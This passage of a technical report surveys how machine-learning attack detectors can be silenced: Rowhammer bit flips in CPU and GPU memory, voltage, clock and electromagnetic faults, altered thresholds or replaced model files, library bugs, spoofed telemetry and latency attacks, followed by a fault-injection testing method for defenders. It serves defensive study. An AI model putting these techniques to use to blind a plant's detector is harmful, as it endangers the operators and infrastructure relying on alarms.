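Targeted attacks generally require more knowledge and more precise flips, because the attacker must preserve most of the model's behaviour. Models built from decision trees make this easier because each record reaches only one leaf in each tree. If a leaf's number changes from −0.5 to −32,768, the model classifies every record that reaches that leaf as "no attack", and all other records get the same score as before. A flip could therefore hide some attacks without changing the scores of most normal records, though the attacker would need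 to know which leaf the attack's measurements reach.

### Rowhammer and the first attacks on models

Early attacks on models were only simulated. In 2019, Hong and colleagues showed that flipping one bit in a 32-bit floating-point weight could lower an image classifier's accuracy by more than 90 per cent. The same year, Rakin and colleagues attacked a quantized ResNet-18 classifier. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) reports that flipping 13 of the classifier's 93 million bits lowered its accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing among 1,000 kinds of object. The overview also notes that the work proposed no practical way to cause those flips.

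Rowhammer is an attack that flips bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. Each bit is stored as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and the capacitors are arranged in rows. Charge leaks away, so the memory rewrites every row many times a second. Each access to a row slightly speeds up leakage in the rows next to it. If a program accesses some rows often enough between two rewrites, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip, even if that row belongs to another program. Older DDR3 memory needed about 139,000 accesses for a flip, but some newer phone and laptop memory needs only 4,800. Manufacturers have added a protection that rewrites the neighbours of heavily used rows early, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around it.

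In 2020, the DeepHammer attack used Rowhammer to carry out the simulated method on real memory. Abumandour and colleagues note that it needed the model's weights, test data and access to the stored model file, which is a lot for an outsider to obtain.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, extended Rowhammer to the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), which many large models run on. They tested three NVIDIA products and found bit flips only on the A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory. They searched four of the card's several hundred memory banks and found eight flips. They then used four of these flips, one at a time, to attack five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights.

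The loss of accuracy depended almost entirely on which bit flipped. Two of the four flips hit the first exponent bit, and either one reduced accuracy from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. ResNet50, the most accurate of the five models, fell from 80.26 to 0.08 per cent with one flip and to 0.02 per cent with the other. The other two flips hit the mantissa, where the largest loss was less than a tenth of a percentage point.

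These figures are the worst result in 50 attempts for each model and flip. Each attempt flipped a bit in a different weight, and all 50 took about half an hour. With one of the exponent flips, it took an average of eight attempts across the models to destroy more than 99 per cent of the original accuracy. The attackers therefore didn't need to choose the weight carefully, as long as they flipped the right bit in it. The same attack failed on 32-bit weights because none of the eight flips lined up with the first exponent bit in that format. Lin and colleagues expected a longer search to find one that did.

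### From a flipped bit to control of the computer

*GPUHammer* reported eight bit flips on a single card, so it did not show how common the weakness was. Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 GPUs in *GDDRHammer* and found nearly all of the A6000s among them vulnerable. Using better techniques, they averaged 129 flips per memory bank, 64 times as many as in *GPUHammer*.

Their attack targeted the tables in a GPU's own memory that record which parts of memory each program may use, rather than the weights. A program without special privileges corrupted its own entry and gained read and write access to all of the GPU's memory, then to all of the main computer's memory.

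In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues corrupted a related table and gained a root shell, a command line with unlimited rights on the machine. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, repeats their count of 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card. He also notes that GDDRHammer and GeForge work only when the computer's IOMMU is disabled, the default BIOS setting. An IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach.

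A third attack, presented in the same week of April 2026, works with the IOMMU on. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) first took control of the memory of an A6000 GPU. They then used the GPU to alter data in the computer's main memory. NVIDIA's driver, a privileged program on the main processor, accepted the altered data without enough checking, which gave them a root shell even on a machine with only one user.

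GPUBreach also changed a single branch in the code of NVIDIA's mathematics library while the code was in the GPU's memory. The accuracy of image classifiers that used the library fell from as much as 80 per cent to zero. Their weights were unchanged, so checking the weights alone would not have detected the attack.

Attackers who control the host don't need a weak memory cell in the right place. They can overwrite any number with any other, including one less conspicuous than 32,768. In the small detector above, they could raise the threshold from 1 to 4. The attack record, at 3.2, would no longer raise an alarm, but a stronger attack still would. They could restore the old threshold afterwards.

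All these GPU attacks assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) was off. The GPUBreach team found two cloud companies that offered A6000 or similar cards with ECC off by default, since it somewhat reduces speed and available memory. The seriousness of the danger is debatable. heise online's *GPUBreach* treats Google's $600 reward to the team as a sign that Google does not rate the danger highly, since rewards for some serious flaws in its Chrome browser reach $43,000.

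### Attacks without knowledge of the weights

The attack that Abumandour and colleagues call CoarseHammer requires no access to a model's weights, gradients or test data. Keeping the weights secret therefore does not stop it, although secrecy would stop an attacker who needs the weights to calculate gradients. CoarseHammer targets the few groups of numbers that quantized models keep at high precision, which in image classifiers are mainly biases. Flipping almost any high-order bit in these numbers is harmful, so the attacker can use whichever flips the memory allows.

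Flipping a high-order bit of a 32-bit bias does a lot of harm because the model adds that bias to every output of one channel, a set of neurons with shared weights. The flip pushes the whole channel to the limit of its range on every input, so the channel no longer carries information and the layers after it receive a constant error.

In simulations where every chosen flip succeeded, CoarseHammer reduced six small and medium-sized classifiers and four language models to chance accuracy in at least 81.5 per cent of runs. On each model, half of the successful runs needed no more than 24 flips. The team then carried out the attack on a real desktop computer with current software and the memory manufacturer's Rowhammer protection in place:

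| Model | Task | Accuracy before, % | Median accuracy after, % | Chance, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Ten kinds of image | 95.9 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| ResNet50 | Ten kinds of image | 96.1 | 21.6 | 11.2 |
| MobileNetV1 | Person in the image or not | 85.4 | 52.8 | 50 |
| DS-CNN | Spoken commands | 92.0 | 9.9 | 9.6 |

The attacker still needs to know the model's architecture, meaning its layers and their sizes. Published research describes several ways to recover it, and plant owners often use standard models. The attacker also needs a program running on the same computer as the model, but the program doesn't need special privileges.

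Further training did not reliably repair the damage. The researchers kept updating the six classifiers over 50 rounds and flipped up to four bits in each round. In four of the models, every run ended at chance accuracy. The two larger models recovered some accuracy between flips, and 44 per cent of the runs on ResNet50 reached chance accuracy. New data may therefore not correct a corrupted weight in a detector that is updated in operation, like the one Knapińska and Furdek use.

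A small model gives an attacker fewer bits to target. When the researchers used only four weak memory locations, fewer than half of the attempts caused a harmful bit flip in the two smallest models, compared with at least 98.9 per cent in the larger ResNets. With more locations, the rate for the small models rose to at least 83 per cent. A 26-kilobyte detector would occupy only about seven of the four-kilobyte blocks in which a computer allocates memory. An attacker may find it hard to flip any of its bits, but a successful flip is more likely to do damage than in a larger model.

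### What image classifiers can show about detectors

Nearly all of these results come from image classifiers, and accuracy means something different for a detector. A model that chooses among 1,000 kinds of object has 999 wrong answers available for each image, so a large error in its calculations reduces its accuracy almost to zero. A detector has only two possible answers, so if it breaks completely, it may flag everything or flag nothing. It hides a physical attack only if it flags nothing.

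Of the models in the results above, MobileNetV1 comes closest to a detector, because it only has to decide whether a person is in the picture. After the attack, it was right about half the time on a test set in which half the images showed a person. That accuracy could come from a model that always answers "person", which would set off an alarm on every image, from one that always answers "no person", which would never set off an alarm, or from one that answers at random.

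The published accuracy losses are therefore good evidence that hardware faults can ruin a model, but weak evidence that they make it fail unnoticed, as an attacker would want. An attacker only needs to move the scores of light-jamming records from just above the threshold to just below it, and this change might barely show up in an experiment that measures overall accuracy. Direct tests on detectors are rare, though Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues have injected faults into malware detectors.

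### Voltage, clock and electromagnetic faults

An attacker can also disturb the processor without changing the memory. A processor works in steps timed by a clock signal. In each step, electrical signals pass through the circuits and must settle before the next tick, when the processor stores the result. They may not settle in time if the supply voltage drops briefly, which slows the circuits, or if the next tick comes early. The processor may then store a wrong value or skip an instruction, so a multiplication can give a wrong product even when the weight in memory is intact.

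*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of security in robots and other machines with onboard AI models, describes how attackers can cause hardware faults with short voltage drops or by disrupting the clock, either by tampering with its pins or through electromagnetic interference. According to *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026), clock faults are more predictable than voltage faults but harder to cause, because the attacker must reach the circuits that distribute the clock signal.

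*BarkBeetle* (2025) tested a decision tree instead of an image classifier, running it on a microcontroller, a small single-chip computer. A well-timed voltage drop made the program take the left branch where the input should have sent it right. The goal was to steal the model, but the same error could send an attack record to a "no attack" leaf. The chip's own protection against voltage faults was switched off, so the experiment shows what can happen on an unprotected device.

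A brief fault affects only the calculation in progress, which limits its use against a detector that scores one record a minute. To hide a ten-minute jamming attack from a detector that raises an alarm after three flagged records, the attacker would have to corrupt about eight of the ten calculations. Each calculation lasts a few milliseconds at most, so every fault would have to come at the right moment and lower the score.

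An attacker can cause electromagnetic faults by holding a small coil near a chip and sending a short, strong pulse through it, which induces currents in the chip's wiring. Sometimes this spoils only one calculation, but it can also change numbers in memory, which has a longer-lasting effect. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) tested this on a small USB device that runs neural networks. They loaded three image classifiers in turn and aimed single pulses at the most sensitive spots on the chip. In 18 to 31 per cent of trials, accuracy dropped below 5 per cent and stayed there until someone reloaded the model.

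The device raised no error and kept producing answers. Pulses were about as effective when it was idle with a model already loaded, so the attacker did not have to time them to a calculation. Checking the model file at start-up would not detect the corruption, because it happens afterwards. But some pulses made the device hang until the researchers cut its power, and staff at a plant would probably notice that.

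The three researchers had seen similar damage when they aimed pulses at a separate memory chip that held a model's weights. A single pulse almost completely destroyed the accuracy of models with floating-point weights, largely because it created "not a number" values. Models with integer weights generally kept much more of their accuracy. VGG-11, the largest model they tested with 8-bit weights, still identified about 70 per cent of images correctly. The pulses had corrupted about the same share of bits in every format, so the difference came from the format itself.

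### Access, and the detector on its own machine

Each method needs a different kind of access, and for most of them the attacker must already have a program on the computer or be able to get near the hardware.

| Route | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Rowhammer on main memory, without the weights | An unprivileged program on the same computer, and knowledge of the model's architecture |
| Rowhammer on GPU memory, to damage weights | A program on the same GPU, with the detector's data in the same part of its memory |
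| Rowhammer on GPU memory, to control the computer | An unprivileged program that may use the GPU; for GDDRHammer and GeForge, also an IOMMU that is off |
| Voltage fault | A connection to the power supply, or control of it through software or shared hardware |
| Clock fault | The clock's pins or wiring, or strong electromagnetic interference |
| Electromagnetic pulse | A coil close to the chip; for the USB device, with its casing off |

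Attackers can sometimes cause voltage faults remotely. In their survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, Wang and Oswald (2024) note that attacks on GPUs often misuse the software settings that adjust voltage and frequency to save power. *DeepStrike* (2021) demonstrated another remote attack on a type of reconfigurable chip that cloud companies let several customers share. One customer's circuits drew power in a pattern that disturbed the voltage supplied to another's, and a small model that reads handwritten digits lost much of its accuracy. The researchers tested the attack on a development board and left tests on commercial clouds for later.

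A plant owner could argue that these attacks don't apply to a detector on its own computer, because no other customers can run a hostile program on the machine and a locked door keeps coils and wires away from the chip. This is largely right for GPUHammer, which needs the attacker's data to be next to the victim's. According to the paper, giving a whole GPU to one protected user prevents this.

GPUBreach weakens the objection because it works on a machine with a single user. The attack still requires a hostile program on that machine, but a dedicated computer usually runs other software besides the detector, such as a database, remote-maintenance software, and updates from several suppliers. A flaw in any of these could give an intruder limited access, which Rowhammer could turn into full control. In the Triton case, attackers reached the safety controllers remotely through an engineering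 workstation.

An intruder with such a foothold may not need Rowhammer. If the compromised program can already write to the model file, changing a weight there is simpler and more reliable. Rowhammer is useful when the owner has set the permissions correctly and left no easier way in. The GPU attacks don't apply to many small detectors, because these models run quickly on an ordinary processor. The owner can omit the GPU, and Rowhammer's target is then the main memory.

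A dedicated machine may be easier to reach physically than a shared one. Cloud companies keep their servers in guarded buildings, but a detector that runs close to the equipment may sit in a roadside cabinet, a pumping station or a vehicle. Someone who opens the cabinet could also cut the power or remove the device, but then the detector stops producing scores and the operator may send a technician. After a successful electromagnetic pulse, the detector keeps producing a score every minute.

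## Attacks through software, data feeds and lost computing time

An intruder who can write to a detector's files can tamper with it without a weak memory cell or a coil. The threshold is usually a number in a settings file, the weights are in another file, and the records arrive over a network connection. The detector also shares its processor and memory with other programs, which can slow it down. These attacks leave every chip working normally, so the computer's hardware error reports stay empty. The signs an operator might notice depend on whether the attacker changes the software, the data or the scoring time.

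### Changed settings and replaced models

An intruder can stop a detector from raising alarms by changing one setting, without altering its model. Under the Chalmers team's rule, three flagged records in a window of ten raise an alarm. If an intruder shortens the window to two records, it can never contain three flags, so the detector never raises an alarm. The model still flags the same records as before, so testing the model alone would not reveal the change.

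Staff are more likely to notice that false alarms have stopped if they watch many channels. Under the original rule, 0.063 per cent of attack-free windows produce a false alarm. If the software examines one ten-minute window after another, that is about one false alarm per channel every eleven days. More than a quarter of all fortnights pass without any, so silence on a single channel looks normal. A network of 100 channels would go from nine false alarms a day to none, which is hard to overlook.

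An intruder who replaces the whole model can keep the false alarms going. With access to the stored telemetry, the intruder could train a new model on the plant's own records, with one kind of jamming labelled as normal, and install it under the old name. The new model would miss that kind of jamming and treat everything else much as before. This has the same effect as a targeted bit-flip attack, but the intruder doesn't have to search for the right bits. The intruder needs records of the jamming to train on. The Chalmers program that keeps an updated model from forgetting old attacks stores such records in its database, so they would be available on a system of that type.

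Replacing a model leaves traces in the file's date and contents, and the program may have to restart to load the new model. Comparing the file with an approved copy reveals the change at once, unless the model is supposed to change.

### Bugs in machine-learning libraries

Most of the code that runs a detector comes from third parties. Knapińska and Furdek took their neural network and support vector machine from scikit-learn, a free Python library, and their decision trees from another public library. A bug in a library can produce a wrong score even when the settings and the model file are unchanged.

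In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) looked for such bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on millions of slightly altered inputs and recording which ones crash it. A wrong answer doesn't crash a program, so the team added code that forced a crash whenever the answer was wrong. They started from a photograph in which OpenCV, a widely used image library, recognised a face. After 10.1 million alterations, they had an image file that Google Photos displayed as a face, but OpenCV drew the file incorrectly and found no face in it. The method produced such an image in all five trials.

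The attacker here supplies only an input, as with an adversarial example. But the fault is in the code that decodes the file. The attack doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so retraining the model would not stop it. The team also tried checking each file's format. This check rejected all but 7 of 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, but it accepted the misdrawn face because that file followed the format.

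Another bug, in a program called Malheur that groups malware samples by their behaviour, let a corrupted archive overwrite the in-memory features of samples that the attacker had not supplied. A similar bug in a monitoring server might let one malformed record change the features of a different channel. The Malheur demonstration ran with a standard protection, the random placement of data in memory, switched off. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get around it.

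Stevens and colleagues found seven bugs and exploited six. One, in scikit-learn and NumPy, the numerical library it uses, made very large numbers lose precision, which greatly changed a regression model's coefficients. Three of the seven received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, because they let an attacker crash the program or run code on the machine. The bugs that only caused wrong answers received none, and developers marked many of them as not worth fixing. A plant that checks its installed software against the catalogue could therefore miss the kind of bug that makes a detector fail silently. The study is old, and developers have since fixed some of these bugs, so it cannot show how common they are now.

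A crashed detector is easier to notice than one that gives wrong answers, but only if the control-room display shows when the last score arrived. If the display shows only alarms, a crashed detector looks the same as a working one that has detected nothing.

### Noise in the most important measurement

An attacker who cannot reach the detector's computer may still be able to change the records on their way to it. Olowononi and colleagues note that wireless links from sensors give attackers more places to attempt this.

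Knapińska and Furdek tested how detectors perform when one measurement becomes useless. They trained a neural network, a decision-tree model and a support vector machine on each of the six attack conditions from the Chalmers testbed, and on all six together. For each combination of model and training data, they estimated how much each measurement changed the model's score, then replaced the most influential one with noise. If the receiver reported that measurement as a minimum, a maximum and an average, they replaced all three. They ran every experiment 100 times and averaged the results.

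They did this twice, once with all 31 features and once with a smaller set of 10 to 12, chosen to make the models faster. The losses below are averages over the three models.

| Attack in the training data | Loss of balanced accuracy, all features, % | Loss after the cut, % |
|---|---|---|
| In-band jamming, light | 7.82 | 9.35 |
| In-band jamming, strong | 0.84 | 9.00 |
| Out-of-band jamming, light | 4.92 | 6.26 |
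| Out-of-band jamming, strong | 5.58 | 6.67 |
| Polarization scrambling, light | 2.73 | 3.08 |
| Polarization scrambling, strong | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| All six together | 3.85 | 5.48 |
| Average | 3.71 | 5.75 |

Without noise, using fewer measurements barely reduced accuracy, and balanced accuracy rose slightly for the models trained on all attacks together. The neural network took up to 25 per cent less time to classify a record, the support vector machine up to 64 per cent less, and the decision trees about half as long. The drawback appeared only when a measurement became unreliable, because the smaller models had fewer others to use.

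For a detector that scores one record a minute, the extra speed isn't worth the lost resilience, because the full-sized network is already fast enough. The speed is more useful on a server that scores thousands of channels.

The choice of model affected resilience more than the number of features did. With all 31 features, the support vector machine lost 8.70 per cent of its balanced accuracy on average, compared with 1.00 per cent for the neural network and 1.43 per cent for the decision trees. With fewer features, the losses were 12.54, 3.13 and 1.59 per cent respectively. Reducing the features made the decision trees twice as fast and barely increased their loss of accuracy.

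Even the 9 per cent loss under strong in-band jamming implies only a modest rise in missed attacks. Recall makes up half of balanced accuracy, so if the noise caused only misses, recall would fall by twice as much, from nearly 100 to about 82 per cent. If the rule were to raise an alarm after three flags in ten minutes, an alarm would still be practically certain, provided the misses were independent. The 9 per cent is an average over three models, though, and one of them may have done much worse.

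### Chosen false values

Noise is a weak test of a detector because an attacker who can overwrite a measurement can also choose its new value. For example, a hypothetical detector averages several measurements, each about 0 in normal operation and about 1 during an attack, and flags a record when the average is above 0.5. The attacker controls one measurement, whose real readings stay between −3 and 3. The noise is spread evenly over the same range.

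| | Ten measurements | Two measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Attack records missed because of noise | None | Half |
| Normal records flagged because of noise | None | One third |
| Chosen value that hides the attack | −4 or lower | 0 or lower |

With ten measurements, the other nine add up to 9 during the attack, so the false value must be −4 or lower to bring the average down to 0.5. No real reading is that low, so a simple range check would reject it. With two measurements, a false value of 0 is enough, and 0 is an ordinary reading. It hides every attack record and causes no false alarms. Noise hides half of the attack records and causes many false alarms, which staff would see within minutes.

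Extra measurements help only if the attacker controls just a few of them. In the Chalmers design, all 31 numbers about a channel come from one receiver in one record, so someone who can alter one of them in transit can probably alter the rest. A complete normal record copied from the day before would then pass any of the three models, with either the full or the smaller feature set. Stuxnet's 21-second recording worked this way, as did the altered optical samples in the Barcelona simulation. Knapińska and Furdek's results apply better to an attacker who controls only some of the measurements, or to a broken sensor.

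The operator's screens usually show the same telemetry that the detector uses. Noise would make the curves jump, but an attacker can choose values that make the channel look healthy. Only a reading from another source can contradict those values.

### When scoring takes longer than the sampling interval

A detector can also give the right answer too late. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that increase the time or energy a model needs to produce an answer. Such an attack may leave the answer unchanged, so a monitor that checks only accuracy may miss it.

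Suppose that a detector in a vehicle receives 20 records a second, one every 50 milliseconds, and needs 30 milliseconds to score each. Then another program on the same computer slows it to 60 milliseconds per record. In every minute 1,200 records arrive and the detector scores 1,000, so the queue grows by 200. After a time t, a new record has to wait

t × (60/50 − 1) = 0.2t.

| Time since the slowdown began | Records waiting | Delay before a new record gets its score |
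|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 200 | 12 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 2,000 | 2 minutes |
| 1 hour | 12,000 | 12 minutes |

If a ten-minute physical attack starts after an hour of this slowdown, it ends before the detector scores the first record of the attack. Every score is still correct, so an engineer who later compared the scores with the true labels would find recall unchanged, although no alarm came in time. When the slowdown stops, the detector needs another 15 minutes to clear the queue.

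Many programs limit the length of the queue and discard records that do not fit. If the queue holds 100 records, the delay in this example never exceeds six seconds, but the detector loses one record in six. If it used to flag 90 per cent of attack records, it now flags 75 per cent. With a tenfold slowdown, to 300 milliseconds, it would lose five records in six. It would still score about 2,000 records during a ten-minute attack, more than enough for an alarm, but it would usually miss an attack that shows in only one record.

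Tests on network intrusion detection also suggest that a detector can drop data without missing more attacks. In *Performance Evaluation in High-Speed Networks by the Example of Intrusion Detection* (2018), researchers sent between 1 and 7 gigabits per second of traffic through Suricata, a program that inspects network traffic with fixed rules instead of a trained model. Suricata analysed 1 gigabit per second and dropped the rest, but the share of attacks it found did not fall as traffic increased. It fell only when the researchers put more attacks into the traffic. This may be because each attack left traces in many packets, some of which Suricata still analysed.

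Gu and colleagues recommend that researchers report the rise in the share of missed deadlines in percentage points. A ratio would be misleading, since a well-designed system normally misses almost none. They also suggest reporting the longest run of consecutive misses. If a rule raises an alarm after three flags in ten records, the longest run matters more than the average, because a long gap may leave too few records for an alarm, while scattered gaps leave enough.

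### Competing programs

A scheduler that gives the detector priority does not fully protect it, because programs on different processor cores still share the path to memory. Bechtel and Yun (2023), in *Analysis and Mitigation of Shared Resource Contention on Heterogeneous Multicore*, tested this on an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer with four cores. It ran software for a car's head-up display, including a task that must process a camera image every 50 milliseconds to work out the vehicle's position. Competing programs increased the position error by up to four metres, even though they had lower priority and used a separate part of the processor's shared cache. When the whole application was running, the most harmful of these programs made the position task drop most of its images and left it unable to reconstruct the vehicle's route.

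Mamandipoor, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *SBA*, report much larger effects on current servers and desktop computers. An ordinary program without special privileges slowed a memory-heavy test program on another core more than a thousandfold, and 4,824-fold in the worst case. On one server, a language model that normally finished a task in 90 seconds took seven hours under attack. On Google's public cloud, the attack slowed the test program 154- to 615-fold. The attacking program moved less than one gigabyte of data a second, so an administrator looking for excessive use of memory bandwidth would not have found it. Intel's built-in bandwidth limit did not stop the attack even at its strictest setting.

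None of the programs in these experiments was an attack detector, and a small detector has two advantages over them. It needs little from main memory, because its 26 kilobytes of weights fit into the processor's cache. In *DeepPicar* (2017), a neural network that steers a model car began to perform noticeably worse only when its memory bandwidth fell below about 300 megabytes per second. The small detector also has time to spare. Even if it took six milliseconds to process one record, the time the Chalmers laptop needed for 100, it would have to run 10,000 times slower before it missed a one-minute interval. That is twice the worst slowdown Mamandipoor and colleagues measured.

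Lost computing time is a serious danger to detectors that score many records a second or run large models, such as those in vehicles. On a slow optical monitor, the database or the program that collects the telemetry may fail before the model does.

### Inputs that take longer to process

Some software takes longer on some inputs than on others, so an attacker who controls the input can slow it down. The Chalmers neural network does the same amount of arithmetic for every record, so no record can slow the model itself. But the model is one step in a longer process, and the time the other steps take may vary with the record.

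*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with driving footage on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles. A neural network finds objects in each camera image, doing the same amount of work each time. A second program, the tracker, matches these objects with those in earlier images, and its work grows with the number of objects. The attackers changed the pixels slightly so that the network reported objects that were not there. The tracker's running time rose, while the network's stayed within one per cent of normal.

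The damage depended on how much the attackers changed the image. When they altered each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, a change people can't see, the total time per image rose by 9 to 47 per cent with a common tracker but stayed within the 33-millisecond limit for every image. Three of the other four tracker set-ups also missed no deadlines, and the fourth was so slow that it already missed some under a smaller change. In a stress test at 32 brightness levels, the worst combination took 13.5 times as long as normal and missed every deadline.

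Random changes affected the number of objects detected much less than chosen changes of the same size did. On six images, the network detected an average of 7.5 objects with no change, 7.3 or 7.7 with random noise, and 10.5 with the chosen pattern. Six images are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result agrees with the difference between noise and chosen values in telemetry.

Limiting the number of objects passed to the tracker restores the speed, but it can discard real ones. With one of the networks, a limit of ten objects per image cut the slowdown from 8 per cent to 1 per cent, but kept only 42 per cent of the objects the network found in unaltered images. An attacker who knew of the limit could try to make the phantom objects rank above the real ones. The attack would then cause real objects to be missed instead of causing a delay.

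Inputs designed to use up computing time may not be practical. A survey by Gu and colleagues discusses how Monteuuis and colleagues re-evaluated four earlier attacks on camera systems, using 15 models and seven kinds of hardware. The attacks did not carry over to other versions or sizes of the same model, so an attacker would have to know exactly which one the victim uses. Monteuuis and colleagues also calculated that on graphics processors the attacks could not cause delays of even a tenth of a second. That calculation covers only one processing step in one family of models, and it leaves out the tracker. Still, a reported tenfold slowdown is hard to judge without knowing the hardware and settings.

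### What the attacks cost, and whether hardware faults are still needed

Research papers usually report the damage to the victim but not the attacker's effort. Gu and colleagues name one study as a rare exception, in which the attacker used about two milliseconds of computing time on each input. The estimates of effort below are therefore judgements based on how each attack works.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Further cost | What the operator could notice |
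|---|---|---|---|
| Changed setting | Permission to write to the settings | Almost none | A changed file; no false alarms |
| Replaced model | Permission to write to the model file | Records of the planned attack, and some training | A changed file, perhaps a restart |
| Library bug | A way to send the detector an input | A long search for the bug | Often nothing, sometimes a crash |
| Noise in telemetry | A place on the data path | Almost none | Erratic readings and false alarms |
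| Chosen values in telemetry | A place on the data path | Knowledge or a recording of normal readings | A conflict with independent readings |
| Competing program | Any program on the same computer | The slowdown must last through the physical attack | Late scores and missing records |
| Costly input | Control of the input | Detailed knowledge of the model | Late scores, phantom objects |

Hardware faults are mostly of academic interest for a detector on an ordinary networked computer, because changing a setting is much easier for an attacker. Stuxnet and Triton both worked through software, and an intruder with administrator rights can change a threshold in seconds.

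This is less true for an intruder who controls only an unprivileged program and has no access to the data path. Such a program can slow the detector, but that achieves little on a system that scores once a minute, so Rowhammer may be the only option left.

Secrecy is a weaker reason to use hardware faults. Stevens and colleagues note that an attacker may prefer a less powerful method if it is harder to discover, and flipping a bit in memory leaves the model file unchanged. But an intruder with full control of the machine can make the same change in memory without Rowhammer.

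Hardware faults make the most sense as an attack when a device's software is well defended but the device itself is not physically protected. A detector in a roadside cabinet may block incoming connections and load only an approved model, but neither precaution protects it from an electromagnetic pulse.

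## Testing how much damage a detector can take

Owners can find out how a detector fails by deliberately damaging a copy of it and checking how its alarms change, a method engineers call fault injection. The test has to use that particular detector and records of the attacks it should catch, because accuracy losses in image classifiers do not show whether the detector would stop raising alarms.

The procedure is the same for a small decision tree and a large neural network:

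1. Run the undamaged detector on a fixed set of labelled records. Store every answer, the recall and the false-positive rate as the baseline.
2. List the places where a fault can occur, such as each weight, each comparison in a tree, and the threshold.
3. Choose the types of fault to inject, such as a single flipped bit.
4. Inject one fault into the copy and leave everything else as it was.
5. Run the same records again and recompute recall and the false-positive rate.
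6. Sort the result into an outcome class, undo the fault and go on to the next one.
7. Repeat the test after any change to the model, including retraining, a new number format or a smaller set of inputs.

Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues tested 144 trained malware detectors this way. These cover 18 kinds of classifier, each with 16, 8, 4 or 2 of the processor's event counters as inputs, and groups of ten classifiers that vote. A software copy of each detector had already matched the original's outputs on all 7,400 samples of program behaviour, so any change in the outputs could come only from the injected fault.

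A plant needs enough attack records in its baseline to measure small losses in recall. With 100 attack records, one changed answer moves recall by a percentage point, and smaller losses can't be measured. The Chalmers recordings contain 1,440 records per channel for each attack condition, so one record moves recall for that condition by 0.07 percentage points. The baseline should use records that were not in the model's training data.

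The malware study used bit flips and stuck decisions, in which a comparison gives the same result whatever the input. One of the decision trees has 115 comparisons. Each comparison has 34 possible faults, because any of the 32 bits in its threshold can flip and its result can stick at "yes" or "no". Multiplying 115 by 34 gives the 3,910 fault sites that the team reports for this tree.

The list of sites for a plant's detector should include the alarm threshold, the standardization constants and the rule of three flags in ten minutes, as well as the model.

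Listing all the faults before starting lets the tester run the same ones again on the next version of the model. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) describes a tool that makes such a list for neural networks. The tester chooses the type of layer and the range of bit positions, and the tool can draw faults in proportion to each layer's size.

### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

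Studies of damaged models usually report the loss of accuracy, which can hide a detector's worst failures because attack records are rare. Suppose that a test set has 10,000 records, 100 of them from attacks:

| Detector | Attack records flagged | False alarms | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 97 | 99 | 98.98 |
| With a fault that hides attacks | 37 | 99 | 98.38 |
| With a fault that adds false alarms | 97 | 159 | 98.38 |
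| With a fault that stops all alarms | 0 | 0 | 99.00 |

The detector that never raises an alarm has the highest accuracy of the four. The two faults in the middle rows have the same accuracy, although one makes the detector miss 60 attack records and the other only adds work for the staff. Balanced accuracy would reveal the silent detector's failure, but a ten-point loss of recall still lowers it by as much as a ten-point rise in the false-positive rate.

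Averaging over faults is also misleading. If one fault out of 3,910 lowers recall by 60 points and the others have no effect, the average loss is 0.015 points. That average helps predict the effect of a random fault, but an attacker who knows the detector will choose the most damaging one.

### Sorting the outcomes

Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues therefore sorted faults by their effect on the defender. Each fault goes into the first class in this table whose condition it meets, so a fault that both hides malware and causes false alarms counts as an evasion fault.

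| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Malformed output | The detector produces no valid decision |
| Evasion | Recall falls by at least 5 percentage points |
| False-alarm flood | The false-positive rate rises by at least 5 points |
| Metric-silent | Recall and false-positive rate both change by less than 0.1 points |
| Lesser damage | Anything else |

A malformed output is the easiest failure to catch, because a simple check outside the detector can flag it as invalid. Without that check, a malformed output can be as bad as an evasion fault, because a score of "not a number" raises no alarm.

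The team set the limit at five points by judgement, because a loss of that size lets one more malware sample in twenty run undetected. When they tried limits from one to ten points, trees still had a smaller share of evasion faults than detectors based on weighted sums.

A plant should set its own limits. Staff might stop trusting the alarms well before the false-positive rate rises by five points. The malware detectors can tolerate more false alarms because they pass suspicious programs to a second check in software. On an optical network, a five-point fall in recall may hardly matter unless the extra misses all come from the same attack.

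*Metric-silent* faults can also do harm. Suppose a detector flags 900 of 1,000 attack records. After a fault, it misses 50 records of polarization scrambling that it used to flag, and flags 50 records of light jamming that it used to miss. Recall is still 90 per cent, but an attacker who scrambles polarization by squeezing the fibre is more likely to go unnoticed. A tester can find such faults by comparing the detector's answers with the stored baseline record by record, and by calculating recall separately for each type of attack.

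### A decision tree and a linear detector

Two of the malware detectors, the decision tree with 115 comparisons and a linear detector, use the same four inputs, but faults can affect them differently.

| | Decision tree | Linear detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fault sites | 3,910 | 25 |
| Evasion faults | 3.9% (154) | 28% (7) |
| Metric-silent faults | 51.5% | None |
| Lowest recall after one fault | 36.9% | 0% |

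The tree's worst fault reduced its recall by 60.1 percentage points, from 97.0 to 36.9 per cent. Another 44 per cent of faults in the linear detector caused many false alarms.

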